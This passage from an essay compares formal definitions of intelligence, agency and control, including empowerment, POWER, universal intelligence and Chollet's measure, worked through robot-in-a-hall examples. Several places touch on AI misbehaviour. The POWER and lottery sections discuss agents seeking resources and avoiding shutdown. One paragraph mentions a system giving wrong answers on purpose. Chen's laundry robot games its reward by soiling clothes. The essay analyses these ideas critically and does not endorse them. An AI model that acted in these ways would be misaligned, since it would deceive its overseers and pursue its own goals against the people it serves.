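Robot C, which takes the nearest door, is harder to interpret. It enters different rooms when the doors change places, so no fixed reward for particular rooms explains its behaviour, but a reward for short walks explains it perfectly. For any policy, we can invent a goal that it serves perfectly, as with the lottery that "wanted" the numbers it drew. The goal can be a utility function that gives 1 for following exactly that policy and 0 for anything else.

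Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of agents, discusses this problem in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). Her solution is to charge for the complexity of the goal. For each candidate goal, we find the shortest program that serves it at least as well as the agent's policy does, and subtract the number of bits needed to describe the goal. The agent's score is the largest difference we can find:

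agency = max over goals of (length of the shortest program that does at least as well − length of the goal's description)

A "goal" here includes a utility function and a way of judging which environments are likely, because we need both to evaluate how well a policy serves the goal.

Suppose a policy takes 1,000 bits to write down. A utility function that rewards only this policy has to contain the policy, so it also takes about 1,000 bits to describe, and the difference is about zero. Now suppose another goal takes 200 bits to describe, and no program shorter than 900 bits serves that goal as well as the policy does. The policy then scores at least 900 minus 200, or 700 bits. Kosoy suggests reading the score as the number of bits in the policy that contribute to its agency. AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal reward-maximiser, has an infinite score, but no computer could run it.

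A policy scores high only if it achieves something that takes much less to describe than the shortest program that would do as well. Robot B scores about zero in a single hall, because "take the door to room 8" is a very short program that does just as well as comparing all the doors. The measure also ignores running time. Even perfect chess earns few bits, because a program that searches every possible game to the end is short, although it would take far too long to run. Kosoy expects to replace these measures of complexity with ones that account for limited computing resources.

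Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argue that we can't identify a utility function from behaviour alone. For example, an agent that always does what is best for one utility function behaves exactly like an agent that always does what is worst for its negative. Kosoy disagrees. She accepts that there is no natural way to assign a utility function to a rock, but expects the choice of function to become more stable as the agency score rises. Her first precise conjecture about this was false, though other versions may be true.

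Even if a version holds, the measure always scores the agent against the goal that makes it look most capable. Robot C's behaviour is a failure if somebody built it to reach high-numbered rooms, but a complete success if they built it to save its wheels. We can't use Kosoy's measure to determine which goal the builder intended, or whether the robot has made a mistake.

### Empowerment

*Empowerment*, the measure of available control that Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced, doesn't require a goal at all. They treated the world as a communication channel that runs from an agent's actions to its later observations. Empowerment is the *capacity* of this channel, or the most information the agent could send through it:

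empowerment = max over *p*(*a*) of *I*(*A*; *O*)

*A* is the agent's action, *O* is its later observation, and *p*(*a*) is the probability that it takes action *a*. *I*(*A*; *O*) is the mutual information between the action and the observation. We choose *p*(*a*) to maximize *I*(*A*; *O*), whether or not the agent would ever act with those probabilities.

If a robot with the key chose each of the eight rooms equally often, we could tell which room it had chosen by seeing where it ended up, so its empowerment is 3 bits. Without the key it can choose between only two rooms, so its empowerment is 1 bit. *Prediction and Empowerment* (Csaky, 2026) proves that in worlds without chance, empowerment is the base-two logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can reach. Chance lowers empowerment. If faulty steering sends the robot without the key into the wrong one of its two rooms one time in ten,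 its empowerment falls from 1 bit to about 0.53.

The result depends heavily on whether the calculation uses the real effects of the actions or the effects the agent expects. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, call the first *objective empowerment* and the second *subjective empowerment*. In the ring of doors, a motor moves the rooms to new positions every night. On any given day each door leads to a different room, so a robot with the key has 3 bits of objective empowerment. If it can't read the motor's position, it expects every door to lead to each room with the same probability, so its subjective empowerment is zero. A robot whose key doesn't fit the locks can make the opposite mistake and believe it has 3 bits when it has 1.

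Wilson and colleagues use the term *true empowerment* for what an agent can actually do, given its mistaken beliefs and the ways its preferences limit its choices. They have no way to calculate it.

Subjective empowerment has been calculated in a simulated maze. One arm contains cheese and the other an electric shock, and a cue reveals which arm has the cheese. An agent that enters either arm stays trapped there. At the start, the agent has three actions but only 1 bit of empowerment, because entering the left or right arm gives it the same odds of cheese. Once trapped in an arm, it has no empowerment. But if it visits the cue first, it can predict a different observation for each of its three actions, and its empowerment rises to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

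Information therefore increased control in this maze, but the result depends on what counts as an observation. In a standard software version of the maze, the agent also observes its own location, so all three actions are distinguishable from the start and empowerment is already at its maximum before the agent knows where the cheese is. Wilson and colleagues suggest counting only the kinds of observation the agent has preferences about. That would solve the problem, but we would again need to know something about what the agent wants.

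Csaky describes a related failure, in which an agent gets most of its empowerment from something irrelevant. Suppose there are ten light switches in the hall, and the robot can set them however it likes before leaving. Their 1,024 possible settings add 10 bits to its empowerment. A robot with the switches but no key has 11 bits, while a robot with the key but no switches has only 3. Csaky also shows that an agent can have either empowerment or knowledge without the other. An agent may be able to set many switches without learning anything about the rest of the world, and an agent that can't move may know everything about its surroundings.

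Empowerment also doesn't distinguish a good program from a bad one, so robots B and C both have 3 bits. Wilson and colleagues call this measure *potential empowerment* and contrast it with *actual empowerment*, which counts only the actions the agent's preferences would lead it to take. They give Polani's example of a footballer in front of an open goal, who could kick the ball anywhere but will only shoot. Knowing exactly what it wants to do lowers an agent's actual empowerment, even when that is the right thing to do. In the maze, an agent that loves cheese always goes to the cue first and then to the cheese, so its actual empowerment is always zero. Robot B always enters room 8 and robot C always enters room 1, so they also tie at zero.

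### Causal entropic forces

In 2013 the physicist Alexander Wissner-Gross and the mathematician Cameron Freer linked intelligence to keeping possible futures open. They imagined a *causal entropic force* that pushes a system toward states from which it has the most varied possible futures:

force = *T* × gradient of *S*

*S* is the entropy of all the paths the system might take over a chosen period, and *T* sets the strength of the force. The gradient points in the direction where *S* rises fastest.

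Wissner-Gross and Freer tested the idea in simulations without programming a goal for each task. The force moved a particle to the middle of a box. It made a cart swing a hanging pole upright and balance it there, a position from which the pole can easily move in many ways. In another simulation, a disc used a smaller disc to free a third disc from a tube too narrow for the first to enter. Two discs also worked together to pull an object within reach. Wissner-Gross and Freer compared these last two behaviours to tool use and social cooperation.

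A corridor with five squares shows how the force works. Suppose a robot moves at random to a neighbouring square at each step, and we look two steps ahead. From the middle square it has two moves each time, which gives four equally likely paths and 2 bits of entropy. From either end it has only one first move and then two second moves, so the entropy is 1 bit. From the other two squares, the entropy is 1.5 bits. The force therefore pushes the robot toward the middle, where the entropy is highest.

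If a robot at the end of the corridor is as likely to bump into the wall and stay there as to step away, two things can happen at each step from any square, so the entropy is 2 bits everywhere and the force disappears. The physicist Bert Kappen made the general objection that if time passes in steps and the random noise is the same everywhere, every starting state has the same path entropy and there is no force. The effect in the corridor comes entirely from how we model the walls.

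The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected in The New Yorker to equating intelligence with keeping options open. An ape that prefers grapes to cucumbers takes the grapes instead of waiting forever to keep both options. People also deliberately give up options when they marry, and this doesn't make them unintelligent. A robot in the hall that acted only to keep its options open would never enter a room, because it would have to stay there. Options are useful to an agent with a goal because it can eventually use one of them.

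### POWER

Instead of ignoring goals, we can give the agent many possible goals and ask how well it could do on average. Alexander Turner and colleagues took this approach in 2021 with a measure they called POWER. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, restates their definition:

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × average of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

The average is over possible reward functions. *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in the current state *s*, and *V*\*(*s*) is the total reward an optimal policy would collect from that state onward. The *discount rate* γ is between 0 and 1, and each step's reward counts γ times as much as the one before. Turner and colleagues subtract *R*(*s*) because the agent can't change the state it is already in. The factor at the front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

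In the hall, the robot enters a room at the first step and then collects that room's reward forever. This is worth γ ÷ (1 − γ) times the room's reward, so the factor at the front cancels out. POWER is simply the average reward of the best room the robot can enter:

| How we draw the rewards | With the key | Without the key |
|---|---|---|
| One random room is worth 1 and the others 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
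| Each room's worth is drawn independently and evenly between 0 and 1 | 8/9 | 2/3 |
| One random room is worth 0 and the others 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the first row, the robot without the key succeeds only if the valuable room is one of the two it can enter. The second row uses the fact that the best of *n* independent draws between 0 and 1 averages *n* ÷ (*n* + 1). In the third row, the key doesn't help because at most one of the two unlocked rooms can be the bad one. The goal distributions in all three rows treat the rooms alike, yet the key multiplies POWER by four in the first, raises it by a third in the second and doesn't change it in the third. POWER can therefore be measured without knowing the agent's goal, but the result depends on the distribution of goals we choose.

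Turner and colleagues tried to reduce this dependence by considering every way of rearranging rewards among states. They proved that if one state offers all the options of another, possibly under different labels, it has at least as much POWER for most of these rearrangements. With the key, the robot has a copy of every option it has without the key, so the theorem applies.

Thorstad objects that such results depend on how we count states. He imagines a "Dreamland" that an agent can enter but never leave. It contains a huge number of connected states, and in all of them the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there, because it offers so many options. One could reply that a sensible agent would value all these states about equally. Thorstad sympathises with this reply, but points out that anyone who makes it can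 no longer rely on counting options, which was the basis for concluding that agents would avoid being shut down.

The same thing can happen in the hall if the builders divide room 1 into a hundred identical cubicles. If we draw a separate reward for each cubicle, a robot without the key has 101 options and a POWER of 101/102, higher than the 8/9 of a robot with the key in the undivided hall. To avoid this, we have to say which differences between outcomes an agent might care about.

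Thorstad also argues that we can infer little about what a particular agent will do from what most possible goals favour, because the agent acts on its own goals and not on rearrangements of them. This is a serious objection to using POWER to predict behaviour, but it matters less if we only want to measure the control available to an agent, which doesn't depend on whether the agent would use it.

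### Comparing sets of options

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defines power without choosing a distribution of goals. It compares positions by the *lotteries* available to an agent, meaning the probability distributions over outcomes that the agent could bring about. One position gives at least as much power as another if it makes available all the lotteries the other does, and strictly more if it also adds new ones.

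By this definition, the key adds power. A robot without it can enter room 1, enter room 2 or choose between them at random. With the key, it can also enter the other six rooms. If we know nothing about which room the robot likes best, there is a 3/4 chance that its favourite is one of those six. A robot offered the key for free would take it in that case and might toss a coin otherwise, so it would take the key with a probability of 7/8.

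Tarsney uses the same reasoning for survival and information. An agent that dies has only one lottery. If it could have produced the same lottery by staying alive and doing nothing, survival gives it at least as much power as dying does. Free information can't remove any lotteries, because the agent can always ignore it. Reading the motor's position in the ring of doors, for example, only adds lotteries.

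But set inclusion often can't compare two positions. If a different key opened rooms 3 to 8 but locked rooms 1 and 2, neither set of rooms would include the other. Tarsney therefore also considers a version that lets us relabel the outcomes, so that six rooms give more power than two, whichever rooms they are.

Some positions remain impossible to rank. Suppose a lottery will decide which of the eight rooms the robot enters, and the robot can influence it in one of two ways. A *veto* rules out one room and leaves the other seven equally likely. A *boost* raises one room's chance to 3/10 and leaves the others with 1/10 each. If the robot likes every room but one, the veto is better, because it guarantees a room the robot likes, while the boost gives it one only nine times out of ten. If it likes only one room, the boost is better, because it gives the robot a 3/10 chance of entering that room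 instead of 1/7.

Tarsney uses this kind of example to prove that no complete ranking of power can correctly predict which position a random agent is more likely to choose, if we assume only that its goals don't favour any outcome in advance. POWER still assigns a number to each position. If we draw each room's value evenly between 0 and 1, the boost gets about 0.578 and the veto about 0.556, but the boost ranks higher only because of how we drew the values. The problem doesn't arise for an agent that can bring about any outcome for certain, because no position could offer it more.

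### Achieving what most goals require

Set inclusion and POWER both measure an agent's position, so robots B and C still get the same score. Another proposal is to measure the agent itself by what it achieves on the way to its goal. Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom have argued that some *instrumental goals*, things an agent wants because they help it get something else, are useful for almost any final goal. These goals include staying alive, learning about the world and acquiring resources. For example, a paperclip maker and a staple maker would both want to harness a lot of energy.

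Under this proposal, an agent is intelligent to the extent that it tends to achieve these convergent instrumental goals. The words "tends to" are there so that an agent with a good strategy doesn't lose credit for bad luck. This definition solves the staple problem because we can compare the two makers by how well they harness energy, without deciding what they should produce. But it rewards agents for gaining resources, not for using them well. If robot C fetched its own key, it would get as much credit as robot B, even though it would then walk through the nearest door to room 1. Over a longer period, this difference might affect the score, since an agent that wastes its resources has fewer left to help it gain more.

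The definition also makes intelligence depend partly on what the agent wants. Suppose a robot without the key can enter room 2 today or spend three days fetching the key and then enter room 8. Each room gives a daily reward equal to its number, and the robot discounts future rewards by a factor of γ per day. Fetching the key is better if 8γ³ is greater than 2, which means γ must be above about 0.63. A robot with γ = 0.5 does best by its own standards if it goes straight to room 2. But it gains fewer resources that way, so under the definition, it is less intelligent than a patient robot.

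The proposal's author accepts this and expects intelligence to usually increase with patience. But an extremely patient agent might put too much effort into unlikely schemes for surviving the end of the universe. Some goals could also make an agent *more* intelligent under this definition. For example, some agents that believe in Newton's physics might happen to enjoy building arrangements of matter that, unknown to them, are working quantum computers. They would gain far more power than other agents with the same mistaken beliefs.

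Agents that want to die as quickly as possible are a harder case, because they will fail to survive or gather resources however cleverly they pursue their goal. Under this definition, having that goal makes an agent unintelligent. But if the agent's builders had hidden the off switch, finding it might take as much planning as any other difficult task. Someone who thinks intelligence is about choosing good means to whatever end an agent has would count this agent as intelligent and conclude that the definition gives the wrong answer.

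One commenter argued that the link between intelligence and convergent goals should be a theorem and not a definition. Convergent goals matter in games with several moves, where an agent can gain something in one move and use it in the next. In a game with one move, an agent can't acquire anything first, but some agents still play better than others. The author answered that important achievements such as inventing new technology take many moves. The commenter replied that games with many moves are a special kind of game, so a definition limited to them is less general.

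The author conceded that a more general definition might exist but was mainly interested in the risks from AI systems that pursue convergent goals. Grading the answers would not solve the problem for one-move games, because a system that gives wrong answers on purpose would look unintelligent, even though it may need to know the right answers to avoid them.

With a measure of intelligence that doesn't assume a goal, we could try to find goals by reversing Kosoy's approach. We would compare agents of the same design and equal intelligence to see how else they differ. The paperclip and staple makers differ in what they eventually produce, which seems to match the difference in their goals. A mouse's brain may not contain anything like a utility function, so the remaining differences between mice may not look much like goals. It is also hard to change only what an agent wants. If we gave the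 paperclip maker a habit of digging ditches and filling them in again, it would behave differently and also become worse at gathering resources.

Another commenter suggested that an agent is more intelligent the more goals it can successfully steer toward. The author wondered how this would apply to a paperclip maximiser, which would never steer toward a world without paperclips. Perhaps we could separate the part of the agent that contains its goal from the rest, and ask what the rest could do with other goals. The commenter replied that we could ask which goals the agent could learn to achieve reliably through further training.

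This distinguishes robots B and C if we can replace their goals. Suppose we tell each robot to enter a room drawn at random. Robot B succeeds every time. Robot A, which runs the same program without the key, succeeds one time in four. Robot C ignores the instruction and takes the nearest door, so it succeeds one time in eight. With paperclip makers or mice, we would first have to find the part that holds the goal.

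## How does control differ from general intelligence?

A robot that can reach any room it is told to enter may still be helpless outside the hall. Legg and Hutter's definition requires success in "a wide range of environments", and Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned this into a formula that adds up an agent's success in all of them:

universal intelligence of π = sum over all μ in *E* of 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

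Here π is the agent's policy, μ is an environment and *E* is the set of environments. *V* is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, and 2^(−*K*) is the weight of μ in the sum.

An environment in this formula includes a goal. At each step the agent receives an observation and a reward, a number showing how well it is doing. A hall that rewards high-numbered rooms is therefore a different environment from one that rewards low-numbered rooms, and the agent has to work out from the rewards which one it is in. The robot's key is also part of the environment, so robots A and B, which run the same program, have the same universal intelligence.

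*E* contains every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. These environments can include coin tosses, because the probability of heads is computable even though the result isn't. Legg and Hutter left out uncomputable environments because nobody could use a computer to test an agent in them, and because most have little structure to learn.

Legg and Hutter also required that the total reward in an environment never exceed 1. Without this limit, the ranking of two agents can depend on when they are compared. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 at every step from the start, while another explores for 80 steps, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1 at every step. After 100 steps the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 steps the second leads by 936 to 900. Which agent is better depends on how much later rewards count. Legg and Hutter didn't want to choose one discount rate for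 every case, so they let rewards shrink over time differently in each environment.

*K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and it depends somewhat on the programming language. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight. The weights differ because infinitely many environments can't all have the same positive weight, and because Legg and Hutter wanted to favour agents that prefer simple explanations. Intelligence tests favour them too. On a test, the expected next number in the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

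A complex environment isn't necessarily difficult. If an environment has an elaborate structure but gives the full reward whatever the agent does, it has a low weight and every agent succeeds in it.

### Three buildings

Suppose there are three buildings, whose descriptions are 1, 2 and 3 bits long. A specialist robot gets the full reward in the first building and nothing in the others, while a generalist robot gets 0.55 in each.

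| Building | Description length | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 bit | 1/2 | 1 | 0.55 |
| Second | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Third | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0.55 |
| **Weighted sum** | | | **0.50** | **0.48** |
| **Average with equal weights** | | | **0.33** | **0.55** |

The specialist wins under Legg and Hutter's weights because the first building counts for more than the other two together. With equal weights, the generalist wins easily. A specialist in the third building would score only 0.125 under Legg and Hutter's weights, so an agent's score depends heavily on which environment it has mastered.

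The full formula also includes every more complicated environment. The weights of all environments add up to at most 1, and the three buildings account for 7/8. If the generalist earns 0.55 in the more complicated environments too, it overtakes the specialist when those environments have a combined weight above about 0.034. A test that used only the three buildings would then rank the robots in the wrong order.

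The chess computer Deep Blue specialises in a game that takes many bits to describe, so even perfect play adds very little to the sum. Legg and Hutter ranked it below a very simple learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after each observation and tries a random action one time in ten. This learner can exploit basic patterns that Deep Blue would miss. They were less sure about people, whose brains are specialised for human senses, and thought some learning algorithms might score nearly as high.

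The weights fall so quickly that an agent raises its score more by improving its reward by 0.01 in a 10-bit environment than by going from 0 to 1 in any single environment of 17 bits or more. A difficult feat therefore raises the score noticeably only if the same ability also helps in many other environments.

The buildings' description lengths are invented, and we can't compute the real ones. To show that a program is the shortest, we would have to rule out every shorter program, including ones that are still running and may never stop. There is no general way to determine which of them will stop. We can find short descriptions, but we can't always know whether a shorter one exists.

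Legg and Hutter suggested approximating the score by testing agents in a sample of environments and using a measure of complexity that also counts running time. José Hernández-Orallo's earlier C-Test used such a measure to grade letter-sequence puzzles and gave reasonable results when people took it.

They didn't think a definition had to be a practical test. For example, nobody can check a sequence of digits for every possible pattern, but if we defined "random" as passing a fixed list of checks, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all.

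### Control without breadth

A thermostat can keep a room at 20 degrees through cold nights and open windows. A virus can make a cell produce thousands of copies of the virus. Both reliably bring about a specific result but can do little else. Optimisation power is the same whether a million bits of steering are all in one narrow task or spread across many.

Yudkowsky included generality in his definition of intelligence, "efficient cross-domain optimization". "Cross-domain" means that the agent can steer outcomes in different kinds of situations, including ones it wasn't built for. In a 2008 post, he pointed out that bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither can do the other's work, while a person can learn to do both by watching them. He thought evolution also worked across domains, since it produced both the bee and the beaver, but that it was extremely inefficient because it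 worked by trial and error on living animals.

The word "cross-domain" in Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence excludes thermostats and Deep Blue, much as "a wide range of environments" does in Legg and Hutter's. But Yudkowsky didn't say how to count domains. Heating a flat and heating a greenhouse could be one domain or two, and how broad a thermostat's abilities are depends on how we count them. Legg and Hutter settle such questions by giving each environment a weight, but nobody can calculate the weights.

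### Ability without control

A weather forecasting system may predict rain accurately without affecting whether anyone gets wet. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, imagines two people who both predict rain, only one of whom takes an umbrella. If intelligence were just the ability to predict, they would be equally intelligent. Chen thinks this is wrong and defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from the prediction. To apply this definition to the umbrella case, we need to know what each person wants, since the one without the umbrella may enjoy the rain.

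An agent can raise its universal intelligence score by predicting well, because some environments reward correct guesses. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, someone repeatedly tosses two coins, and the player wins a dollar by correctly guessing the number of heads. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. If they are biased, a good player will notice and change the guess. The guesses affect the reward but not the coins, so an agent can do well here without controlling anything except its own winnings. It would still do badly in the many environments where it has to act to change what happens next. Legg and Hutter thought that succeeding in the real world takes more than being an "insightful spectator".

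Suppose a child correctly completes a page of pattern puzzles without caring about the result. She shows ability, but she hasn't moved anything toward an outcome she prefers, so she has exercised no control. She will still get full credit on a test that rewards correct answers. If she instead gets bored and ticks boxes at random, she will score no better than a child who can't do the puzzles.

Legg and Hutter accepted that an agent with no goal might be intelligent in an abstract sense, but said its intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequences. This is reasonable for an agent that will never act, but less convincing for the child, who might try hard tomorrow if someone offered her a prize. Her ability concerns what she *would* achieve under other conditions, which is closer to available control than to exercised control.

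### Efficiency in learning

Several researchers have defined intelligence by something other than success. We can compare their definitions by applying them to the thermostat, the forecasting system and the generalist robot. The generalist would probably score highest on universal intelligence and the thermostat lowest, with the forecasting system in between if it can learn to predict things other than the weather.

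The AI researcher François Chollet thinks success is the wrong thing to measure, because developers can buy it with programming or with practice. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, gives the example of OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players, but within days of its public release, players who weren't champions found ways to beat it reliably. Chollet instead defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Each task contributes roughly:

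skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

*Priors* measure how much of the task's solution the system already contains before training. *Experience* is the relevant new information it receives during training. Chollet measures both relative to the length of the shortest program that solves the task. *Generalisation difficulty* is the share of that program that can't be obtained from the system's starting knowledge or from the shortest program that performs perfectly in training. The final score is an average over a chosen set of tasks, weighted by how much we value each.

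To see why generalisation can be difficult, suppose a system has to label numbers as true or false. In training it learns that −0.75 is false and 0.15 is true. The rule "positive numbers are true" is short and fits both examples, but it fails on −0.1 if the right answer is "true". A system that stored both examples and copied the label of the nearest one would get this right, although its program would be longer.

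Suppose two robots learn to find their way around a new building equally well, so each has a skill of 1. The generalisation difficulty is 0.5 and both start with priors of 0.2. The first robot needs experience of 0.3 and scores 0.5 ÷ 0.5, or 1. The second has to see the same corridors repeatedly, which brings its experience to 0.8, so it scores 0.5 ÷ 1, or 0.5. Someone who tested the robots only after training would think they were equally intelligent.

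By this measure the thermostat scores about zero, because an engineer worked out the solution in advance. Chollet considers such a program no more intelligent than a sheet of paper with a proof written on it. If the forecasting system no longer learns, it too is only the product of an intelligent process, though its training process could score well if it needed few weather records. The generalist ranks first if it learned its way around the three buildings in a few visits. If its builders programmed in the routes, it ranks no higher than the thermostat, though it still earns 0.55 in every building.

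Chollet disagrees with Legg and Hutter about which tasks should count. The *no free lunch theorem* shows that all optimisation methods do equally well on average when every possible problem is weighted equally. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure, because it weights problems unequally. Chollet grants that the problems we meet in our universe aren't an even sample of all possible ones. But he concludes that a measure of intelligence always needs a chosen range of tasks, and that the only range we can study meaningfully at present is the one relevant to humans.

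Chen objects that if intelligence is learning efficiency, it declines with age, because children learn better than adults. This conclusion may be less absurd than it sounds, since we sometimes call children quick and adults knowledgeable. In Chen's other example, which is harder to dismiss, one student learns the first 90% of a subject faster and another learns the last 10% faster. Chollet requires comparisons to use a fixed level of skill, which gives a definite answer at each level, but the first student may be more intelligent at one level and the second at another.

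Chollet's ARC tests, which are based on the definition, use visual puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard to solve by memorising. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a test may measure skill at that kind of puzzle instead of general intelligence.

### Coping with too little

Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". An intelligent system has to deal with situations that it doesn't fully understand and doesn't have time to analyse completely. Chen explains that Wang cares more about how well a system uses what it has than about whether it succeeds. Chen also cites a 2018 survey of AI researchers and engineers in which 56% agreed with Wang's definition, the highest share for any of the nine definitions tested.

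Wang points out that most people don't consider an ordinary sorting program intelligent, although it is useful. The program has a complete method for its task and never has to improvise. The thermostat ranks last for the same reason, since it responds to the temperature but never changes its rule. The forecasting system qualifies if it keeps revising its methods as the climate changes and has to finish each forecast on time. It could outrank the generalist if the generalist has stopped learning. An average reward of 0.55 doesn't measure how well a robot copes with what it doesn't know.

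Crosby and Shevlin's *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Wang, suggests giving task success a slightly larger role in defining intelligence, which would better match how we talk about animals and human experts. We might hesitate to call a chess player brilliant if she lost every game, even if she made excellent use of her limited knowledge.

Legg and Hutter argue that the definition of intelligence shouldn't include resource limits. If every real agent has limited resources, the definition doesn't need to mention them. If some new kind of computer removed the limits, it would be strange to deny that the resulting, enormously capable machines were intelligent. They also argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. These arguments also count against Yudkowsky's word "efficient".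 They are weaker against Wang, who asks what a system does when it has too few resources, rather than dividing its success by the resources it uses.

### Human abilities as the standard

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. This returns to the human standard that McCarthy and Yudkowsky wanted to avoid. To measure these abilities, it uses the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed by studying which test results tend to go together.

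The score has ten parts, each worth 10%: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. A system with perfect general knowledge but no other ability therefore scores 10%. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out movement and touch to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and limbs.

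The thermostat scores zero. A forecasting system that handles only weather maps scores close to zero, but a system that learned to predict text could score well in several parts if its predictions answered the questions. The generalist robot might rank below the text predictor, because navigating buildings contributes little to the score. The bored child does well as long as she answers correctly, even if she never uses her abilities to get anything she wants. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that neither this approach nor Chollet's specifies whether performing tasks on request is enough for general intelligence.

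Chollet argued in 2019 that AI researchers shouldn't use human classifications of ability as a strict template, since psychologists still disagree about them. He also wanted to exclude abilities such as reading and writing, which people acquire through experience. Legg and Hutter worried that a program could pass human intelligence tests with a separate trick for each type of question. Hendrycks and colleagues reduce this risk by specifying a broad collection of abilities without fixing the questions, so that testers can keep using new ones. A high score on their test still means that a system resembles an educated adult in certain respects. It doesn't measure how much the system could control, and they say that it doesn't directly predict which jobs AI will automate.

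### Objections to the agent, the environment and the reward

Universal intelligence depends on dividing the world into an agent and an environment that rewards it. Chen argues that if intelligence means maximising reward, greedy agents seem the most intelligent, because they take as much as they can at every stage. Yet we usually admire a child who leaves one marshmallow uneaten to get two later.

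This objection doesn't apply to a measure that uses total reward. In one of Legg and Hutter's environments, the agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb up for no reward and then slide down for a large one. Over two steps, climbing and then sliding earns more than five times as much as resting twice, so a greedy agent that stays at the bottom gets a low score.

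Chen anticipates this reply and argues that we can't tell foresight from luck by looking only at the final total. In Legg and Hutter's example of such luck, a man points to one $10 note after another and hands over each note if you say "yes", but he will shoot you if you say "yes" to the thirteenth. Someone too dim to notice the pattern might say "no" to that note and survive. Universal intelligence reduces the role of luck by averaging over chance and adding up results from many environments, most of which don't punish sensible inferences in this way.

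Chen also describes a laundry robot that is rewarded for cleaning dirty clothes and starts soiling clean ones so that it can wash them again. Chen thinks this conflicts with our idea of intelligence, but the robot has found an effective way to achieve the badly chosen goal it was given. A robot too simple to think of this would be more convenient to own, but not more intelligent. The framework does fail if the agent can set its own reward directly, as Legg and Hutter acknowledge, because the perfect agent would then give itself the maximum reward forever.

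Chen also objects that definitions based on adapting to environments are too broad, because they would count a virus that can infect several species as intelligent. The best reply is that intelligence comes in degrees. A virus that infects several hosts has a little breadth, but it would fail in nearly all the environments in Legg and Hutter's sum.

Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) argue in *Open Ended Intelligence* that the usual picture of intelligence starts too late, because it assumes an agent that already has a boundary, abilities and a goal. All of these have to develop, and Weinbaum and Veitas consider that development itself a kind of intelligence. On their view, general intelligence starts with finding the problems to be solved.

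One can reply that we don't need to explain where agents come from to measure and compare them. If it's unclear whether the agent is a company or one of its employees, we can draw the boundary each way and measure both. But the two scores may differ, and the definition doesn't specify which boundary to use.

Weinbaum and Veitas also argue that no goal could be fully general, because any action that serves some goals harms others. Universal intelligence doesn't require such a goal. The agent receives rewards as it goes along, so it can learn to seek high-numbered rooms in one hall and low-numbered rooms in another. It may also have to find problems for itself. For example, nothing rewards the agent for climbing the slide, so it has to discover that reaching the top is worthwhile. But its ultimate goal of maximising reward never changes, and Legg and Hutter's framework doesn't explain how an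 agent could come to want something else.

Their last objection, that the definition leaves out environments containing other intelligent agents whose goals may change as they interact, is overstated. In Legg and Hutter's formula, what happens next can depend on everything the agent has done so far, so an environment can include an opponent who learns from the agent's moves and changes its plans. However, the opponent must be computable. AIXI, the agent with the highest possible universal intelligence, isn't computable, so the formula excludes environments in which an agent faces AIXI.

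## Is a rich or powerful agent more intelligent?

Giving a robot a key to the other six rooms raises its available control from 1 bit to 3 bits without changing its program. Money does much the same for a person. If intelligence is control, then inheriting a fortune seems to make someone more intelligent. Hanson raised this concern in 2008, commenting that it was not yet clear what distinguished Yudkowsky's measure from wealth and power. Yudkowsky answered that he didn't equate intelligence with the number of bits an agent achieves in one arbitrary domain, and promised to address the rest in his next post.

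In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalls a conversation in which he defined intelligence as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person objected, asking whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel accepted that he had in effect defined intelligence as power, and that by this definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

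The definition also seems to go wrong for agents with no power. One of Yudkowsky's readers imagined a vast AI with sensors and electricity but no robot arm, internet connection or human contact. However well it thought, it would control nothing. Another reader asked whether Deep Blue would stop being intelligent at chess if nobody moved its pieces. Someone replied by asking how we could then tell Deep Blue from a heavy metal box, and another comment joked about a tree that was an excellent chess player but couldn't communicate. We call Deep Blue intelligent at chess, and not the tree, because we know what Deep Blue does when it has a board. So even an ability that an agent can't currently use is an ability to control something, given the right connections.

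### Moving the agent to other environments

One way to separate an agent from its possessions is to test it without them. The forum post *"Intelligence" vs. other capabilities and resources* objects to Legg and Hutter's informal definition because a billion dollars would vastly increase the poster's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. A commenter replied that having a billion dollars is a fact about the state of the world. In Legg and Hutter's formula, money is part of the environment, like the robot's key, so an agent brings only its reasoning.

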